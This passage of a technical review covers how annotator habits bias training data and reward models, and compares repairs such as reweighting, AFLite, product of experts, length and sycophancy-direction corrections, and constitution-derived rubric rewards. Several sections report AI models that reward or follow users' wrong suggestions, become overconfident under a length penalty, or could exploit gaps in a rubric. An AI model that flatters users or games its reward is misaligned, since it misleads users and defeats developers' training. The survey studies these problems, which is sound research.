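The framework also includes an audit of finished models, which uses 200 prompts divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Its measures include how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it moves on to advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of training. The framework is still a proposal, and nobody has tried it on real rater data. The pilot couldn't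 show that stress caused a pattern, partly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3's training.

### Comparison with careful relabelling

Statistical searches can show that a feature predicts a label, but deciding whether the label is wrong takes a more reliable judgement than the original annotator's. A developer could skip the search and have experts relabel a random sample. If a habit has produced wrong labels on 2% of items, the chance that n relabelled items include none of them is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149.

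A single example would look like a slip, so recognising a habit takes more:

| Examples of the habit wanted | Random relabels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 149 |
| 3 | 313 |
| 5 | 456 |
| 10 | 782 |

The experts must also notice what the examples have in common. If another 10% of the labels contain scattered errors, a sample of 456 will include about 9 errors from the habit and 46 scattered ones.

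Random relabelling takes a lot of work when a habit is rare. In RVL-CDIP, the notice about a missing image appears on 494 of 400,000 pages, so a developer would have to relabel about 2,400 random pages for a 95% chance of seeing one. A search for words that predict a label would find the notice easily, because annotators labelled 375 of the 494 pages "advertisement", which gives a z-score of about 64 if the 16 categories are equally common. Reading 20 of those pages would then be enough to show that the label is wrong.

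Having experts relabel a random sample can still reveal habits that a search misses, because an expert may recognise sarcasm or a false claim that no list of words captures. This works less well for preference pairs, where an expert may choose differently only because of taste. If the experts share the annotators' convention, they will approve the wrong labels both in a random sample and in the pages a search picks out.

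## Removing a habit from the data, the training or the model

Relabelling doesn't always fix a habit that a developer has found. There may be too many affected items, or their labels may already be correct. SNLI's workers, for example, kept contradicting captions by writing that someone was asleep, and those sentences were correctly labelled as contradictions. Other repairs keep the labels and change which examples the model trains on, how it learns from them, or how the finished reward model scores answers. Some of these repairs work only if the developer can say what the habit is.

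### Dropping or reweighting examples

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, tried to remove SNLI's telltale phrases by down-sampling, deleting every training pair that contained even one. They searched the hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that appeared in at least 50 training pairs and had the same label more often than a chosen threshold. "Video games", for example, came with the label contradiction 85.2% of the time. A developer using this method needn't know the phrases in advance, but must suspect that the clues are short phrases in the hypothesis.

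The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, a network for comparing sentences. Hard pairs are test pairs whose patterns all point to a wrong label.

| Threshold for deletion | Training pairs kept | All test pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 80% | 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| 70% | 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| 60% | 19.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% |
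| 50% | 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Deleting a third of the data raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 2.7 points, or only about nine of the 327 pairs. Stricter deletion narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs mainly by making the model worse on the easy ones. The examples left after deletion were better than a random selection, since a random 4% of the data gave only 48.9% on the hard pairs, but this didn't make up for the lost examples.

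Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept every pair and changed its weight in training to

1 / P(label | hypothesis)

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis estimates the probability of each example's label, using held-out predictions, and the example is weighted by the inverse of that probability. If 88% of hypotheses with "sleeping" were contradictions and 6% had each of the other two labels, a contradiction would get a weight of about 1.1 and the others about 17. The three labels would then have equal total weight among these hypotheses, so "sleeping" would no longer predict the label. Because a small error in a low probability can change the weight greatly, Zhang and colleagues also added a smoothing term that limits the largest weights.

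Zhang and colleagues tested the method on JOCI and SICK, two datasets whose pairs people had labelled but not written. Reweighting MNLI raised accuracy on JOCI from 41.2% to 48.6% and on SICK from 56.7% to 57.2%, but lowered it on MNLI's matched test from 76.2% to 66.7%. Reweighting SNLI raised accuracy by only about 0.6 points on each outside dataset and lowered it by eight points on SNLI. They leave open whether developers should remove such clues, since some may reflect how people naturally write.

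Reweighting can also magnify scattered errors. If an annotator accidentally labels a contradiction containing "sleeping" as "entailment", then before smoothing, that wrong label has about 15 times the weight of a correct one. The developer could run a label checker first, but it would also flag the real exceptions, which reweighting depends on.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering deletes examples that a model finds easy to predict, so the developer doesn't have to know what the habit is. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheap version called AFLite for a set of commonsense problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

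1. Train a language model on a small random part of the data, use it to turn every other item into an embedding, and discard the small part.
2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that match its label.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
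5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

An item scores 0.95 if the classifiers predict its label correctly in 38 of 40 splits. Repeating the procedure exposes clues that stronger clues had hidden. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the SNLI items left after one round with a single model, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure had reduced the data to the same size.

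Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer:

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| 182,000 pairs kept by AFLite | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Trained on a third of the data, the model did better on the tests for all three shortcuts, although it still failed on most of the subsequence and constituent pairs. Its results on the constituent pairs also varied widely between training runs. On other tests of inference, filtering usually made little difference.

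AFLite may discard good examples, because it gives an item the same score whether the item is predictable because of a habit or because it is a clear case. On stricter settings, which left 92,000 SNLI pairs, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may have removed genuinely easy examples. In ImageNet, it kept unusual pictures of monarch butterflies, including a cocoon, and removed typical ones. An image network trained on the filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of especially difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

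AFLite may also concentrate scattered errors, because a random wrong label is hard to predict. If 2% of 550,000 labels were random errors and the filter, in the worst case, kept them all while reducing the data to 92,000 pairs, they would make up 12% of what remained. But in a test on artificial data, AFLite removed most of the labels that the researchers had deliberately flipped.

### Letting a biased model absorb the shortcut

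Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, kept all the data and changed the training. They first trained a deliberately biased model that could use only the shortcut. For word overlap, this was a linear classifier with five features, such as the percentage of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. They then froze it and trained the main model alongside it, a method known as product of experts. For each class c, the combined prediction is

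combined probability of c ∝ p_c · b_c

where p comes from the main model and b from the biased one. Training improves the combined prediction by adjusting only the main model, which the developer later uses alone.

Suppose there are two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and 90% of the training pairs with complete word overlap are entailed. The biased model gives these pairs b = 0.9 for "entailed". If the main model starts undecided, at p = 0.5, the combined probability is

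0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9

With the cross-entropy loss, an entailed pair pushes the main model towards "entailed" with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and an exception pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.9. Entailed pairs are nine times as common, so the pushes cancel and the main model learns nothing from overlap. It can reduce the loss further only by using other evidence, such as word order.

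Now suppose the word order of a new pair makes "not entailed" four times as likely as "entailed". An ordinary model would combine this with odds of 9 to 1 from the overlap and give "entailed" a probability of 69%. The main model, which uses only the word order, gives it 20%.

Clark and colleagues tested several versions of the method on data where the shortcut stops working:

| Shifted test | Score on shifted test | Score on ordinary test |
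|---|---|---|
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Reading comprehension with a distracting sentence | 42.5 → 51.8 | 80.6 → 75.9 |
| Trivia about places, with none in training | 41.2 → 47.8 | 59.3 → 57.7 |
| Questions about images, with different common answers | 39.2 → 52.1 | Not reported |

The HANS result comes from the plain product. Giving less weight to examples that the biased model got right worked slightly better on HANS, scoring 69.2, and scored 83.5 on the ordinary test. Clark and colleagues point out that losses on ordinary tests are expected, because the shortcut is useful on them.

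The plain product assumes that the shortcut and the other evidence are independent once the label is known. To test what happens when they are not, the researchers added a marker at the start of each hypothesis that usually gave away the label, and a code at the end that showed when the marker was random. The biased model received only the marker. On examples with a random marker, the main model learned to offset the biased model's mistakes by lowering the probability of the label the marker suggested. When used alone, it gave that label a probability of only 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

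The other three results in the table come from a version that avoids this by letting the main model set how much weight the biased model gets on each example. This version needs a penalty to stop the main model from giving the biased model no weight. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

All these versions require the developer to know the shortcut well enough to build a model of it. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes this requirement by using an ordinary weak model as the biased model, which picks up shortcuts during training. However, a weak model also learns some simple patterns that are correct, and this weakens the main model's training signal for those patterns.

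Product of experts also needs training examples that are exceptions to the annotators' habit. If annotators label every pickup "car", the biased model can learn that pattern, but the data has no examples that would train the main model to label a pickup "truck".

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also correct a finished reward model instead of retraining it on rewritten answers. For length, the simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each extra word. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces this fixed deduction with a small model that learns how the score varies with length. It reports improvements in both best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

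Another approach removes a direction inside the reward model. Just before its last layer, the model represents a prompt and answer as a list of numbers, h. In a study from March 2026, Fein and colleagues took the average h for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents verbosity. The corrected list is

h − (p · h) p

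which has no component along p. The last layer then calculates the score as usual. The developer must know the habit in order to choose the two groups of answers, but doesn't have to know how the habit affects the score.

They tested this on five reward models with school mathematics problems, where extra explanation shouldn't make a correct answer lose to a wrong one. An older model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when that answer was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. Removing the direction reduced the rate for verbose answers to 46.6%, so the model had been rewarding length and could hardly recognise correct answers. Newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias. One chose the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose, and removing the direction raised the rate for verbose answers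 to 75.5%.

The method also worked for expressions of doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction removed almost all of this penalty. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by less than one point.

It worked much less well for sycophancy. The researchers added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and measured how often each reward model followed it. They counted wrong suggestions only on questions that the model had answered correctly without help, and right suggestions only on those it had got wrong. The table averages their results over four sets of questions:

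| Reward model | Followed a wrong suggestion | Followed a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Removing the direction made most of the models somewhat less likely to accept a user's mistake, but the AllenAI model became more likely to do so on mathematics problems (from 75.6% to 88.7%). All five models also became worse at accepting help, and in every case this loss was larger than any gain in rejecting mistakes. The direction represents agreement in general, so removing it also discourages agreement when the user is right. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived avoids this problem only because it assumes the developer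 knows when the user is wrong.

### Rewards that a person can read

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (September 2026) replaced the usual reward model with a rubric. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long description of how Claude should behave, into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used 89 of these. A language model scores each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers fitted the weights to answer rankings that also came from language models.

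Some habits show up in the weights. When Gemma, an open model from Google, supplied the rankings, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. With two other models, the weight was close to zero or negative. The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy, used the reward to pick the best answers from a fixed pool, and trained each model on those answers. They asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty reduced the difference between the ratings for all three models, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

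A developer can also prevent such mistakes by never allowing a negative weight on a desirable behaviour or a positive weight on an undesirable one. The rankings then determine only how much each behaviour matters. This method produced similar results.

In another experiment, the researchers added gender stereotypes to preference labels for job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and applied them to film recommendations too. Policies trained with rubrics changed little, even without sign constraints. The rubric measures whether an answer treats people differently because of their gender, but not which gender benefits, so the reward cannot directly represent the stereotype.

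The developer doesn't need to know which habits the labels contain, but can correct only those that the rubric measures. The model that scores the items may also have its own habits. Gaebler and colleagues selected answers from a fixed pool, so their results don't show what a policy would do under reinforcement learning, where it could learn to give answers that exploit gaps in the rubric.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

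The correction of one habit can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their experiment with a small Llama model, they subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
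| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model became more confident while giving more wrong answers to open questions, and its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether it was right. The model probably became more confident because qualifications add length, so the penalty discouraged them. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the extra errors, because shorter answers also leave less room for working out a problem.

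Sycophancy is also linked to length. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight models to descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the Llama experiment.

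Developers usually test a correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another habit or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on the policy being trained. If a policy's short answers are careful summaries, a length penalty will favour those, but if they are confident guesses, the same penalty will favour the guesses.

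They also re-examined a published length correction. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers on one set of questions, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-N sampling chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation overstated how well the correction worked.

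None of 30 published works on such corrections reports enough evidence to rule out these failures. Lamparth and colleagues list five in which quality fell in some setting, including a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues. Fein and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that length corrections often "overcorrect" and hurt performance. This is likely wherever a good answer has to be long, because a fixed penalty per word applies to the words of a complete proof as much as to padding.

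Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimising at least two different policies against it, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. This test could still miss a shift to an unmeasured feature.

### Changing how people produce the labels

Researchers have tested a few changes to annotators' instructions. Parmar and colleagues found that students repeated a phrase less often when their instructions contained no examples. Sap and colleagues found that workers rated fewer tweets in African American English as offensive after reading a note about the dialect. Neither group trained a model on the new data.

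The evidence for written criteria is narrower. The review of RVL-CDIP showed that people can apply new definitions fairly consistently, but someone still had to choose the definitions.

Other measures are mainly recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging more varied wording and collecting data in several rounds, but warn that this takes more time and money. Clark and colleagues mention two question-answering datasets, CoQA and QuAC, whose creators tried to stop annotators from reusing words from the text, but don't compare this approach with unrestricted writing.

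A more varied group of annotators can expose a habit only if some of them don't have it. Recruiting by race may not achieve this, since the white and Black participants in the later study by Sap and colleagues gave similar ratings to posts in African American English. It follows from Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people shouldn't rate answers to their own prompts, but this idea remains untested.

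None of these studies compared all the repairs on the same data, so the table below combines their results with the reasoning above. It includes Dawid-Skene for comparison.

| Repair | Must the developer know the habit? | Scattered errors | One annotator's habit | A convention shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per item, combined by Dawid-Skene | No | Removes most | Corrects it if the others don't share it | No effect |
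| Down-sampling or reweighting | Only the kind of clue | May magnify them | Weakens a recurring clue | Weakens the clue, can't correct labels |
| AFLite | No | May concentrate them | Weakens a recurring clue | Weakens the clue, can't correct labels |
| Product of experts | Usually | May magnify them | Works if a simple model can capture it | Works only if the data contain exceptions |
| Length correction or removal of a direction | Yes | No effect | Weakens it in the scores | Weakens it in the scores, may strengthen another habit |
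| Rubric with constrained signs | No, but the rubric must cover it | Mostly average out | Limits it | Limits it, unless the scoring model shares it |
| New criteria and relabelling | Yes | Replaces old slips with new ones | Removes it if the new annotators don't share it | Removes it if annotators follow the new criteria |
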